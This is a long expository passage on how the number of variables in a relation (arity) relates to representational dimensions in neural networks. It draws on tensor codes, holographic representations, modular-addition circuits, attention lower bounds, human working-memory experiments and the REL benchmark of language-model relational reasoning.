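*Efficient Estimation of the ANOVA Mean Dimension* (Owen and Hoyt, 2021) applies a related measure, the mean dimension, to a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The mean dimension is the average number of inputs per ANOVA term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. It is 1 for an additive function and n for a function that consists only of an n-way interaction. The network first calculates a score for each of the ten digits, and a final softmax operation turns the scores into probabilities.

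The mean dimension of the scores was between 1.35 and 1.92, so the network mostly used the pixels one, two or three at a time. After the softmax, the mean dimension was between 3.4 and 8.8 when the pixel values came from all the digits pooled. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, and products contain higher-order interactions. Researchers who report an interaction order for a network therefore have to state which output it describes.

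The pixels in these tests varied independently, unlike those in real images, where neighbouring pixels tend to match. Owen and Hoyt tried 13 ways of sampling the pixel values and got similar scores each time. In general, though, how the inputs are sampled can matter a great deal. The parity of two bits has a mean dimension of 2 if both bits are fair. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the mean dimension falls to about 1.2, because either bit alone then predicts the parity well.

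A concept can also have a low effective dimension but a high arity. The value of the mortgage portfolio depends on 360 monthly changes, even if their effects are nearly additive. A person could follow the calculation by adding one effect at a time, but could not work out the portfolio's value from only two or three of the changes.

### Renaming and the choice of vocabulary

Halford and colleagues consider the objection to the reduction test that any relation becomes binary if each of its combinations gets its own name. For example, one could call the event in which John played tennis at the school "JTS". A single list of pairs then records every event: (JTS, John), (JTS, tennis), (JTS, school), and so on. If this is allowed, no relation has an arity above two.

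Halford and colleagues answer that someone has to make up the names. To assign "JTS" to the right event, a person must already consider John, tennis and the school together, which is the ternary relation that the names were supposed to remove. Shorter names avoid this but don't always work. For example, "JT" for John playing tennis doesn't distinguish an occasion at the school from one at the park. They add that people are unlikely to have suitable names ready for a task they have never seen.

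This answer works well for new concepts, which matter most when people try to learn from a network. It works less well for familiar concepts. Someone who has already learned the names can use them as chunks, like the reading on a speedometer, so the concept relates fewer variables for that person.

Arity therefore depends on vocabulary only in that it changes when people merge several variables into one or split one into several. Relabelling the values of a single variable, such as converting kilometres to miles or numbering the days of the week, does not change arity, because the same combinations remain allowed under their new labels.

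Interaction order can change when the variables are transformed. Velocity written as V = s/t has an interaction order of two, but taking logarithms gives log V = log s − log t, which has an interaction order of one. The relation has three arguments in both forms.

An arity is meaningful only together with the list of variables it counts. If the arity is used to judge whether a particular person could grasp a concept, the list should use variables that the person already understands. Experts and beginners may need different lists, so the same concept can have a different arity for each.

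### Looking for arity in a network's activations

The counts so far come from analysing a concept or a function. Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, instead looked for traces of arity in the activations of three Llama 3.1 language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The prompts, 100 for each arity, were artificial texts that stated relations with a known number of arguments, r, from three to six.

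The method tests whether the tokens that fill a relation's slots have a consistent arrangement in activation space. Kobrosly compressed each activation vector to 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, then described every token in the prompt by its coordinates along the k strongest directions. A group of k tokens gives a k × k table of coordinates. The sign of the table's determinant shows whether the turn from the first token to the second is clockwise or anticlockwise when k is 2, and whether the arrangement is left-handed or right-handed when k is 3. Swapping two tokens reverses the sign, so the result depends on the order of the arguments.

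Kobrosly then used entropy to measure how mixed the signs were across many groups. Entropy is 0 if all the signs agree and 1 if they are evenly divided. Kobrosly compared the true groups with scrambled groups, in which tokens from other relations in the same prompt filled the same slots. For example, if 18 of 20 true groups have the same sign, their entropy is 0.47. If the scrambled groups are evenly divided, their entropy is 1, and the difference is 0.53. If the model represents a relation with r arguments as a single r-way arrangement, the difference should be largest when k equals r.

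It was, in all 12 combinations of model and arity. The differences at k = r were:

| Arguments | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

These figures come from the layer that gave the best result for each combination, which could have exaggerated them. To check this, Kobrosly chose the layers using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The differences were nearly the same and all clearly above zero.

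A further test used several wordings. In some cases it also added the relation's token to each group, which should move the peak from r to r + 1. The peak was where expected in 22 of 24 cases, including all eight for the largest model. The two exceptions were narrow misses, one in each of the smaller models.

The test has a weakness in how it locates the peak. A relation with r arguments has no groups of more than r argument tokens, so the expected value of k was always the largest one tested. Adding the relation's own token raised both the expected value and the maximum. The smaller groups also mixed different selections of slots, with some containing the first and second arguments, for example, and others the first and third. If each selection has its own typical sign, the signs look inconsistent when the selections are mixed, even if each selection is consistent. This could favor the full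 group, and Kobrosly's controls do not exclude this explanation. The smaller groups also carried some signal, so a peak at r does not mean that the model represents the relation only as a whole.

Position in the text may also contribute, because the arguments of a true relation appear in the same statement, while those of a scrambled group come from several statements.

In a separate experiment, Kobrosly tested whether changing such an arrangement affects a model's answers. The prompts contained a grid in which YES and NO marked which rows and columns were linked. When Kobrosly replaced the arrangement of activations at these markers with one from a prompt with a different grid, the answers of the two larger models switched almost completely. Shifting only the average activation had almost no effect. The experiment did not vary the number of arguments, so it does not show that the models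 use the arity signal.

The study covers one family of models, and the two larger ones ran with their parameters compressed to four bits each. A more important limitation for counting variables is that the prompts fixed the arity in advance, and the method requires knowing which tokens fill which slots. The method also counts arguments as written, so a four-argument relation that reduces to simpler ones would still count as four. A researcher would need to apply the reduction test separately.

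## Why neither count fixes the other

The design of the network determines how the number of variables in a concept relates to the number of dimensions it takes up. In some designs, every extra variable multiplies the number of units a relation needs (a unit is a part of the network that holds one number). In others, extra variables need no extra units, but they make retrieval noisier, training slower or the calculation longer.

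### The tensor code

The two counts are most closely linked in the tensor code of Halford and colleagues, which stores a relation as a grid of numbers, each the product of one entry from the label vector and one from each argument vector.

Suppose the label "barks" is (1, 0) and "meows" is (0, 1), while dogs are (1, 0) and cats are (0, 1). The four products are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "dogs bark" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "cats meow". Their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1), stores both facts in four units. To check whether a fact is stored, we multiply the sum by that fact's products, position by position, and add up the results. The products for "cats bark" are (0, 1, 0, 0), so the total is 0 and that fact is not stored. For "dogs bark", the total is 1, so that fact is stored.

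Storing more facts doesn't require more units. Halford and colleagues stored addition and multiplication facts in the same grid without interference. Looking up a missing argument is also fast if all the units work in parallel. It takes at most eight steps for a relation with five arguments, compared with four for a relation with one.

The drawback of the grid is the number of units it needs. A relation with k − 1 arguments needs k vectors, one of them for the label, so if each vector has n elements, the grid has nᵏ units. This number grows polynomially with the length of the vectors and exponentially with the number of arguments. For example, doubling the vector length for a ternary relation multiplies the number of units by 2⁴ = 16, and adding an argument when the vectors have eight elements multiplies it by eight.

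Even with this strict rule, the size of a grid does not reveal the arity. A grid of 4,096 units can hold any of these relations:

| Arguments | Elements per vector | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64² = 4,096 |
| 2 | 16 | 16³ = 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 8⁴ = 4,096 |
| 5 | 4 | 4⁶ = 4,096 |

The grids differ in how many distinct fillers each slot can have. The check on barking cats works because the vectors for dogs and cats are perpendicular, and a slot can have only as many mutually perpendicular fillers as its vector has elements. The unary relation can therefore have 64 different fillers, but each slot of the five-place relation can have only four. As in superposition, slightly overlapping vectors allow more fillers but may be confused with one another.

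The exponential growth in units is also less rigid than the formula suggests. In one simulation, Halford and colleagues represented a label and four arguments with 16-element vectors, which requires a complete grid of 16⁵ = 1,048,576 units. They removed 93.75% of the units, leaving 65,536, the size of a complete grid for a label and three arguments. The reduced grid still reliably distinguished stored facts from others. How many units they could remove depended on how full the grid was, and performance worsened as the number of arguments rose. They therefore describe the limit as soft.

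### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, describes a code in which the size does not grow with the number of arguments at all. It combines two vectors by circular convolution, which adds up groups of their products so that the result is as long as each original. For (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the tensor code would keep all nine products. Circular convolution adds them in three groups of three:

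- 1×3 + 0×0 + 2×1 = 5
- 2×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 6
- 0×3 + 2×0 + 1×1 = 1

The result is (5, 6, 1). Plate represents the sentence "Mark ate the fish" as

eat + agent ⊛ mark + object ⊛ fish

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution. If each vector has 512 elements, the whole sentence also has 512. Adding a third role, such as the instrument, would leave the length unchanged. The tensor code with vectors of the same length would need 512³, or about 134 million, units for a label and two arguments.

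The first drawback is that decoding is noisy. To find out who ate the fish, a system convolves the sentence's vector with an approximate inverse of "agent". This returns the vector for Mark plus random-looking errors from the rest of the sentence. Longer vectors reduce the errors, but every additional pair in the sum increases them, so one vector can hold only so much structure, though the limit is soft. Plate's remedy is chunking, in which a new vector stands for part of the structure.

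The second drawback is the need for a clean-up memory, which compares the noisy result with every item the system might need and returns the closest. Plate estimates that a 512-element vector can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. That is only about 60 bits, ten for each of the six items, which is enough to recognise the items but not to reconstruct them. The clean-up memory has to supply the rest. In Plate's simulations it stored every item in full, which takes 524,288 numbers for 1,024 items of this length. Any new chunks have to be stored there too.

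Halford and colleagues argue that the saving may be "more apparent than real" for relations with many facts. Suppose one vector holds both 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. It records that the first numbers are 2 and 4, the second numbers are 3 and 5, and the totals are 5 and 9, but not that the 2 belongs with the 3. Each fact needs its own vector or identifying label, and in the worst case storing them all takes more space than the tensor code. Circular convolution is therefore compact when storing a single fact with many arguments, and the tensor code when storing many facts with few arguments.

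### Modular addition

Researchers designed both of these codes by hand, but training can produce other solutions. The best-studied example is modular addition, where sums restart from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The relation has three arguments, a, b and their result c, and any two of them determine the third. The network had one layer, which represented each token with 128 numbers and had 512 hidden units in the part that processes each token separately. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also learned to answer nearly all the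 others correctly.

The researchers worked out how the trained network does this:

1. It turns each number into an angle and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113.
2. It combines the cosines and sines of a and b to get those of a + b. For angles α and β, the cosine is cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score that depends on the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This cosine is largest when c is the correct answer.

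With a single frequency of 1, the scores would be hard to tell apart, because the correct answer would get 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network instead used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5, while an answer that is off by one gets about −2, the sum of the cosines 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97.

Each frequency needs two directions, like the weekday circle, so five frequencies need ten. The matrix that turns the 512 hidden units into scores had a rank of about ten, and an approximation using only these ten directions differed from it by less than 0.55%. The cosines explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The network thus relied on about ten directions in a 512-unit layer for a relation among three variables.

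The number ten does not follow from the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, or 6 to 16 directions. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, used half as many frequencies as there are numbers, rounded down. For 113 numbers, that would be 56 frequencies and 112 directions, the most that 113 points can span once their average is subtracted. The relation's arity is three in every case.

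Circular features also appear outside transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses them in a two-layer fully connected network, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds them in networks that process their input one item at a time.

The arity can also rise while the answer's representation stays the same size. The total is a single angle for each frequency however many numbers are added, so ten directions could hold the total of five numbers as well as the total of two. But the calculation grows. Written out in full, the cosine of a total of two angles has two products, while the cosine of a total of five has 16 products with five factors each. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained networks to compute such totals for two, three, four or five numbers. All of them went through grokking,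 a sudden change from memorising the training examples to answering new ones, but the effect became weaker as the number of inputs rose.

### Sparse parity

The parity of k bits has k + 1 arguments even after reduction, but one output is enough for the answer.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a version of this task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the correct answer is the parity of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter.

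One of the tested designs has a single hidden unit, which adds up the relevant bits and applies a wave function to the total. With a cosine wave, the output is cos(π × number of ones), which is 1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd, so one unit can represent the parity of any number of bits. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, needs at least k of them for k bits. The width a relation requires therefore depends on the type of unit, even when the arity is the same.

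Arity does make the solution harder to find. If a learner guesses which bits are relevant and gets one wrong, its answers are right exactly half the time, the same as if it had gotten them all wrong. A learner that only checks guesses therefore can't tell when it is close. A string of 30 bits has 435 possible pairs but 27,405 possible sets of four.

Barak and colleagues tested strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones. Every type of network they tried learned every combination within 100,000 training steps in at least some runs. On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string length, and the power rose with the number of relevant bits. Earlier theoretical work had shown that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot avoid this kind of growth if the answers contain a constant amount of noise. Making the networks wider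 gave diminishing returns. In one test with 40 bits, three of them relevant, the training time levelled off at large widths.

The output of such a network is a single number that separates odd from even. Someone who examined only that number could not tell whether it depends on two bits or twenty.

### Pairs and triples in attention

Arity can still limit what a network of a given size and design can do. The clearest results concern attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying two short vectors element by element and adding the products. Each token then receives an average of information from the others, weighted toward those with higher scores.

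*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network must decide for each number whether that number and some number in the list add up to a multiple of M. In Match3, it must decide whether the number and two others do. If M is 10 and the list is 1, 2 and 7, no pair adds up to a multiple of 10, but all three numbers together do, which looking at the pairs separately would not reveal.

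One attention head can solve Match2 for a list of any length using vectors of only three elements. It uses the same method as the modular addition network. Each number is represented as an angle, and the cosine of the sum of two angles is largest when their numbers match. A head can compute that cosine from two products.

Match3 is far more expensive for a single layer. If the layer has H heads, each with vectors of m elements and p bits per element, it cannot solve the task for long lists when

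m × p × H ≤ cN / log log N

where c is a constant. Since log log N grows extremely slowly, the layer has to grow almost in proportion to the list.

In the proof, two people each hold half of the input and want to know whether their lists have an item in common. In the worst case, they have to exchange about as many bits as there are possible items. Sanford and colleagues show that the two people could solve this problem with a layer that solves Match3, and that the layer's size limits how many bits they would have to exchange. A small layer would let them succeed with fewer bits than the worst case requires, so no small layer can solve Match3.

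This argument leaves open whether a small layer could succeed by storing each number with extreme precision. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with infinitely precise numbers, a single layer needs longer vectors, more heads or a larger output network as the list grows.

A layer that scores three tokens at once avoids this obstacle. Sanford and colleagues showed that a single head of this kind, called third-order attention, solves Match3. The layer no longer has to be large, but it takes longer to run, because a list of 1,000 tokens has a million ordered pairs but a billion ordered triples.

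Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduced this cost with Strassen attention, which scores a triple by adding up scores for its three pairs. That is enough for Match3 because of how a square expands:

(a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2bc + 2ca

The square is zero only if the three numbers add up to zero, yet no term in its expansion contains more than two of them. The relation has three arguments, but this test of it has an interaction order of two. Two heads with eight-element vectors solve the task for inputs of any length, in time that grows as about N²·³⁷ instead of N³.

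These proofs concern what a network can represent, and training might not find the solutions, so Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained networks on the tasks. Strassen attention clearly outperformed standard attention. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) tested a different remedy on Match3: storing a vector for every pair of tokens. In shallow networks, this worked better than both standard and third-order attention, even with the same amount of computation. All the designs performed poorly when training examples were very scarce.

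### When a relation breaks into pairs

A relation's arity as written does not determine how much computation attention needs, because some ternary relations reduce to pairs. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, give the example of working out which country Sam lives in from the facts that Sam lives in Toronto and Toronto is in Canada. The relation involves a person, a city and a country, but the city determines the country, so it reduces to two lists of pairs, person with city and city with country.

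A single layer of standard attention still needs almost as many heads as the lists have items to answer such questions. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed a form called tree-attention that needs only one head and takes about as long as standard attention, since the time for both grows as N². It scores the links between person and city and between city and country, but not the link between person and country. The layer can therefore total the country information once for each city and reuse that total for every person.

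Strassen attention includes the third link, so the total for a city would differ for each person, which is why it takes longer. Third-order attention, which multiplies all three vectors together, takes longer still, and the versions for t tokens take time that grows as Nᵗ. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no exact method is substantially faster. Tree-attention can also follow longer chains, of any fixed length, in N² time.

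Additional layers can have a similar effect. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that two layers of standard attention can answer questions like the one about Sam. Sanford and colleagues show that two small layers can solve a version of Match3 in which two of the three numbers are next to each other. The first layer adds neighbouring numbers, and the second finds a match for one of these sums, which is a task about pairs. They suggest that language models may use clues such as word order to link subjects, verbs and objects in this way. They conjecture, but do not prove, that adding layers does not remove the difficulty of the full Match3 task.

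A low arity does not guarantee that a task is easy for a network either. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes a task in which the network must find the smallest value of 2(1 + x · y) over all pairs of points x and y in a list of points in three-dimensional space. The paper proves that this is hard for a single layer. Two layers with one head each and six-element vectors can approximate the answer as closely as required.

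The resources needed to compute parity depend on the network's design. A single unit with a wave-shaped activation function can compute the parity of n bits. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) considers a different design, a single attention layer followed by a ratio of two polynomials. For this network to compute parity, the number of heads times the degree of the ratio must be at least n/4, which is 16 for 64 bits. The length of the vectors does not appear in the bound, so longer vectors cannot make up for too few heads.

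### Four combinations

The examples in this section cover all four combinations of few or many dimensions and few or many variables. In the table below, the number of variables is the number of arguments that remain after reduction, and more than four counts as many. The cutoff for dimensions is ten directions, which is somewhat arbitrary.

In the tensor example, each possible fact has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. A relation with five slots and four possible fillers for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible facts, and therefore 1,024 directions. In the parity example, the single direction is the output.

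| | Up to four variables | More than four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten directions | Addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer: three variables, about ten directions | Parity of four bits: five variables, one direction |
| More than ten directions | Addition modulo 113 in a multilayer perceptron: three variables, about 112 directions | Five-place relation in the tensor code: five variables, 1,024 directions |

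## How many variables people and models can relate at once

A 2005 experiment is the most direct test of the four-variable limit on human reasoning. In 2026, a team of AI researchers graded problems for language models by a similar count, which allows a rough comparison between people and models.

### The 2005 experiment

People usually split a hard problem into easier parts, so a test of how many variables they can relate at once needs problems that are difficult to split. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others.

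*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) describes a later version of the task, about people's preferences for cakes. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 3, a difference of 5. They rate fresh carrot cake 6 and frozen carrot cake 4, a difference of 2. Freshness therefore matters more for chocolate cake, by 5 − 2 = 3 points, which is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. In a three-way interaction, this 3-point difference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. In a four-way interaction, the size of that change depends on a fourth variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low in fat, so describing the pattern correctly requires all four variables.

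In the 2005 study, 30 academics saw graphs of interactions among two to five fictitious variables and completed sentences to describe the graphs correctly, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the study. The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data. The researchers timed them and asked after each problem how confident they were. The problems were unfamiliar, so participants were unlikely to have chunks ready for them.

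In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too. The paper quotes a comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process together.

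Higher-order interactions also need more bars, which could itself make them harder. With two values per variable, a three-way interaction has eight bars and a four-way interaction has 16. Du and Sun controlled for this by comparing each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions, which together also have 16 bars. Of their 86 students, 63 solved both problems with paired three-way interactions, and 50 solved both four-way problems. The four-way problems also took about a quarter longer.

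Each problem had four possible answers, so about five students would have got two right by guessing. Four-way interactions were therefore harder than three-way ones, but most students could still solve them. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding that the 30 academics fell to chance on them.

### Whether the outcome counts as a variable

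The number four has slightly different meanings in the 1998 theory and the 2005 experiment. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so by their rule a four-way interaction relates five variables: freshness, flavour, icing, richness and the rating. But the University of Queensland's release calls a four-way interaction "a four-dimensional task", which leaves out the rating.

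The 1998 limit of one quaternary relation corresponds to a three-way interaction, while the 2005 limit is a four-way interaction. The wording of the problems may explain the difference. Du and Sun note that it presents a preference, such as the preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, as a single entity. This merges the rating and freshness into one chunk and leaves four variables: the preference, flavour, icing and richness. It is uncertain whether participants thought of the problems this way.

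The ambiguity matters for judging a new concept only near the limit. People can relate four variables, including the outcome, under either way of counting. Five is doubtful, and six corresponds to the five-way interactions on which the academics performed at chance.

### What the limit covers

The limit applies only to a task's most demanding step. Halford and colleagues illustrate such a step with the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The same facts are easy to follow in three short clauses: the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. To understand the original sentence, a reader has to find the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two, and English speakers have no ready method for finding them one at a time.

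Storing information is also different from relating it. When people add 79 and 86 in their heads, they may work out that 9 + 6 = 15, then hold the 5 in memory while they add the tens. The 5 does not affect that addition, so it does not count toward Halford and colleagues' limit, which covers only the numbers that affect a calculation as it happens.

The limit does not apply to the contents of chunks a person has already learned, or to vision and other specialised processes. Halford and colleagues argue that specialised processes have a much higher capacity, but that each works only on a particular kind of input and people cannot reprogram them by thinking. A person may therefore recognise a pattern that depends on many variables without being able to reason about how they are related.

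Learned associations are another exception. In one type of experiment, researchers train an animal to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Pigeons trained this way tend to choose B over D, although they have never seen that pair. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, the reply to the 1998 commentaries, points out that models of simple learning explain these choices by how strongly the animal has come to prefer each item, without any inference from "B beats C" and "C beats D". Correct answers alone therefore do not show that a person, an animal or a network has related the variables.

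According to Halford and colleagues, capacity varies between people and may also change with a person's physical state, the time of day or drugs. Children develop it gradually and, by the theory's estimates, can typically process relations between two variables at about age two and among three at about age five.

### Objections and later evidence

Pascual-Leone, a psychologist who commented on the 1998 paper, objected that whenever people do well on a task that seems too complex, a defender of the theory can say they must have chunked or segmented it. The reply is that people cannot process variables separately if those variables interact, and that the theory predicted several effects before anyone observed them. One of these effects concerned the balance scale, a task in which children judge which side will tip.

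This answer is convincing where researchers have independent evidence of how people do a task. They have no such evidence for a concept that nobody has seen before, so a count of its variables is a prediction that still needs testing. According to the reply, Pascual-Leone's position implies that people can process seven dimensions at once from the age of 15. But 30 academics later failed on five-way interactions, which is evidence against a number that high.

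Sweller, another commentator, argued that differences between age groups might reflect expertise instead of capacity. Halford and colleagues replied by citing experiments in which they trained children on every part of a task until the children stopped improving. Complexity still had a large effect, especially on younger children, and training helped only those who were old enough, according to the theory, to have sufficient capacity. Both sides agree that experience also helps by providing new chunks.

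A third commentator, Navon, questioned experiments that measure capacity by having people do two tasks at once. Performance may drop because the tasks interfere with each other, not because they exhaust a shared capacity. The reply describes a design that avoids this problem, in which researchers measure how well people do a second task alongside an easy version of the main one, then use the result to predict how they will do on a hard version alone. Interference cannot explain a successful prediction, because there is no second task to interfere with the hard version. The objection does not apply to the 2005 experiment, because participants did only one task.

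*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* (2016) argues that having to remember information for later use also makes a task harder, even if the information is unrelated to the current step. This does not contradict Halford and colleagues' limit, because they had already separated storage from processing. But it means that a task can be too hard for a person even if no step relates more than four variables.

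Other work suggests that the links between items are harder to hold in memory than the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving a word that was not on it, so they remembered the words but had lost track of which belonged where. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022) suggests, as a working hypothesis, that holding as few as three such links may be unstable.

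In *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects in a kanji pair list*, Phillips, Niki and Luo used brain imaging to compare the number of items directly with the number of arguments. They showed six Japanese students lists of three pairs of written characters and then asked whether a test pair had been on the list. Some lists had six different characters, in the form AB, CD, EF, so either character was enough to identify its pair. Others had four, in the form AB, CB, AD, so identifying a pair could require both.

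The lists with four characters produced more activity in prefrontal and parietal regions, which support working memory. This fits the view that relations, and not just the number of items, determine the load. But the evidence is weak because the study had only six participants and its main comparison did not correct for the large number of brain locations tested. The students made more errors on the six-character lists, an average of 6.2 compared with 2.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

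### High-dimensional codes in brains

A brain limited to relating about four variables at once could still use more than four numbers to store them. Even in memory experiments, a few items can carry many values.

In *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions* (1997), Luck and Vogel briefly showed people a set of objects, then showed it again after a short delay, sometimes with one change. People were nearly perfect at telling whether the set had changed when it had up to three objects, and did worse with larger sets. Remembering each object's colour, orientation, size and whether it had a gap seemed no harder than remembering one of these features. People could apparently hold 16 feature values as long as they belonged to only four objects.

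Later experiments challenged the claim that extra features do not make objects harder to remember. *Visual Working Memory Declines when More Features Must Be Remembered for Each Object* (Oberauer and Eichenberger, 2013) and *Remembering Complex Objects in Visual Working Memory* (Hardman and Cowan, 2015) found that performance fell as the number of features per object rose. The number of objects is therefore not the only limit. However, these experiments test memory for objects, and a person can remember four objects without working out any relation among them.

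Recordings from individual brain cells show the difference between variables and dimensions more clearly. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed activity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. The trials differed in three variables: the first object, the second object and the type of memory test. These variables had 24 possible combinations. When the monkeys answered correctly, the dimensionality of the activity was close to the maximum for 24 combinations.

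Many of the cells responded to particular combinations of variables, which can make relations between variables easier to read out with a weighted sum. Suppose one cell's activity is x and another's is y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of these two activities shows whether x and y differ. If a third cell is active only when both are 1, its activity is xy, and the sum x + y − 2xy is 1 when x and y differ and 0 when they match. The third cell adds a dimension to the representation without adding a variable.

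Dimensionality fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although the neural activity still carried information about the objects they had seen. A high-dimensional code may therefore help an animal use a few variables correctly. The result is only indirect evidence about people, but it shows that monkey brains, like artificial networks, use many dimensions for few variables.

### Language models on a similar scale

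*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) introduces REL, a set of problems that applies relational complexity to language models. The paper defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent sources of variation that a solver must represent at the same time to carry out a reasoning step. It distinguishes this from operand complexity, which is how hard it is to work out the values being related. For example, comparing the chemical formulas of two molecules and finding the largest structure they share both involve relating two things, but the second task has a higher operand complexity.

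The models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, all released in November and December 2025. Their developers have since released stronger models, so the scores below are for AI systems from about a year ago.

In the algebra problems, the model had to find a missing number in a grid or cube of numbers. It chose from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the table, n is the number of entries in a row.

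| Rule | REL's count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All entries are the same, or each adds a fixed amount to the one before | 1 or 2 | About 91% even on the largest grids (30 × 30) |
| Every row has the same n values in a different order | n | About 12% for Claude and Gemini on 30 × 30 grids; GPT-5.2 fell by nearly 40% |
| The last entry in a row is the sum of the others, some with a minus sign | n | 21% for GPT-5.2 on 9 × 9 grids; the others did no better than guessing |
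| Each entry is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small cubes, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each entry is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small cubes, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each entry is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% |

The sums of four and five entries give the cleanest comparison, because the rules differ by only one number. Accuracy on these problems rose with the size of the cube, probably because a larger cube gives more examples of the rule. So the amount of input does not explain why the sum of five was harder.

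The biology problems concern homoplasy, in which similar stretches of genetic sequence arise separately in distant branches of a family tree. Each model received a set of sequences and the tree, and had to identify every species or group involved. The average accuracy of the three models fell from 35% with four groups to 1% with 25. The number of groups explained more of the variation in accuracy than any other factor the researchers measured, including prompt length.

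The chemistry problems concern isomers, which are molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms. Models averaged 65.7% accuracy at judging whether all the molecules in a set had the same formula, a task to which REL assigns a complexity of two. Their accuracy rose from 56.0% with five molecules to 71.0% with 50. They scored an average of 38.1% at finding the largest structure shared by a set, which also has a complexity of two. When asked to list the isomers missing from a set, which REL treats as more complex, they found 26.0% of them.

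These three chemistry scores are not strictly comparable, because each uses a different measure of success. REL also rates the third task as the hardest in operand complexity, so its low score may not be due to the number of variables.

### Does REL follow the most-demanding-step rule?

REL's definition, like Halford and colleagues', refers to a single reasoning step. But several of REL's counts include everything that affects the answer, even when a solver could deal with it one piece at a time.

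For example, a person can calculate a row sum by keeping a running total and handling any minus sign separately. Under Halford and colleagues' rule, this calculation has a complexity of three, whether the row has nine entries or 900. REL instead assigns a complexity of nine to a nine-entry row.

If the rule is that every row has the same values, a person could take each value from a complete row and look for it in the incomplete one. Each step compares only two values, but REL counts 30 variables for the largest grids. REL does apply this kind of reasoning to the isomer task, where it counts two variables however many molecules there are, because the solver can compare each molecule with the shared formula in turn.

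REL's counts also differ in whether they include the answer. The count for a sum of four earlier entries is four, which leaves the answer out. But when the last entry in a row of nine is the sum of the other eight, the count is nine, which includes the answer.

One possible defence of the high counts is that the solver also has to discover the rule. In a 9 × 9 grid, each of the eight columns being added can have a plus or minus sign, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. A pattern has to work for every complete row, so the solver cannot choose the signs independently. Halford and colleagues also accept that planning a procedure can be more complex than carrying it out. But a solver can test the patterns one after another, so the difficulty may come from the length of the search rather than the number of variables in any one step.

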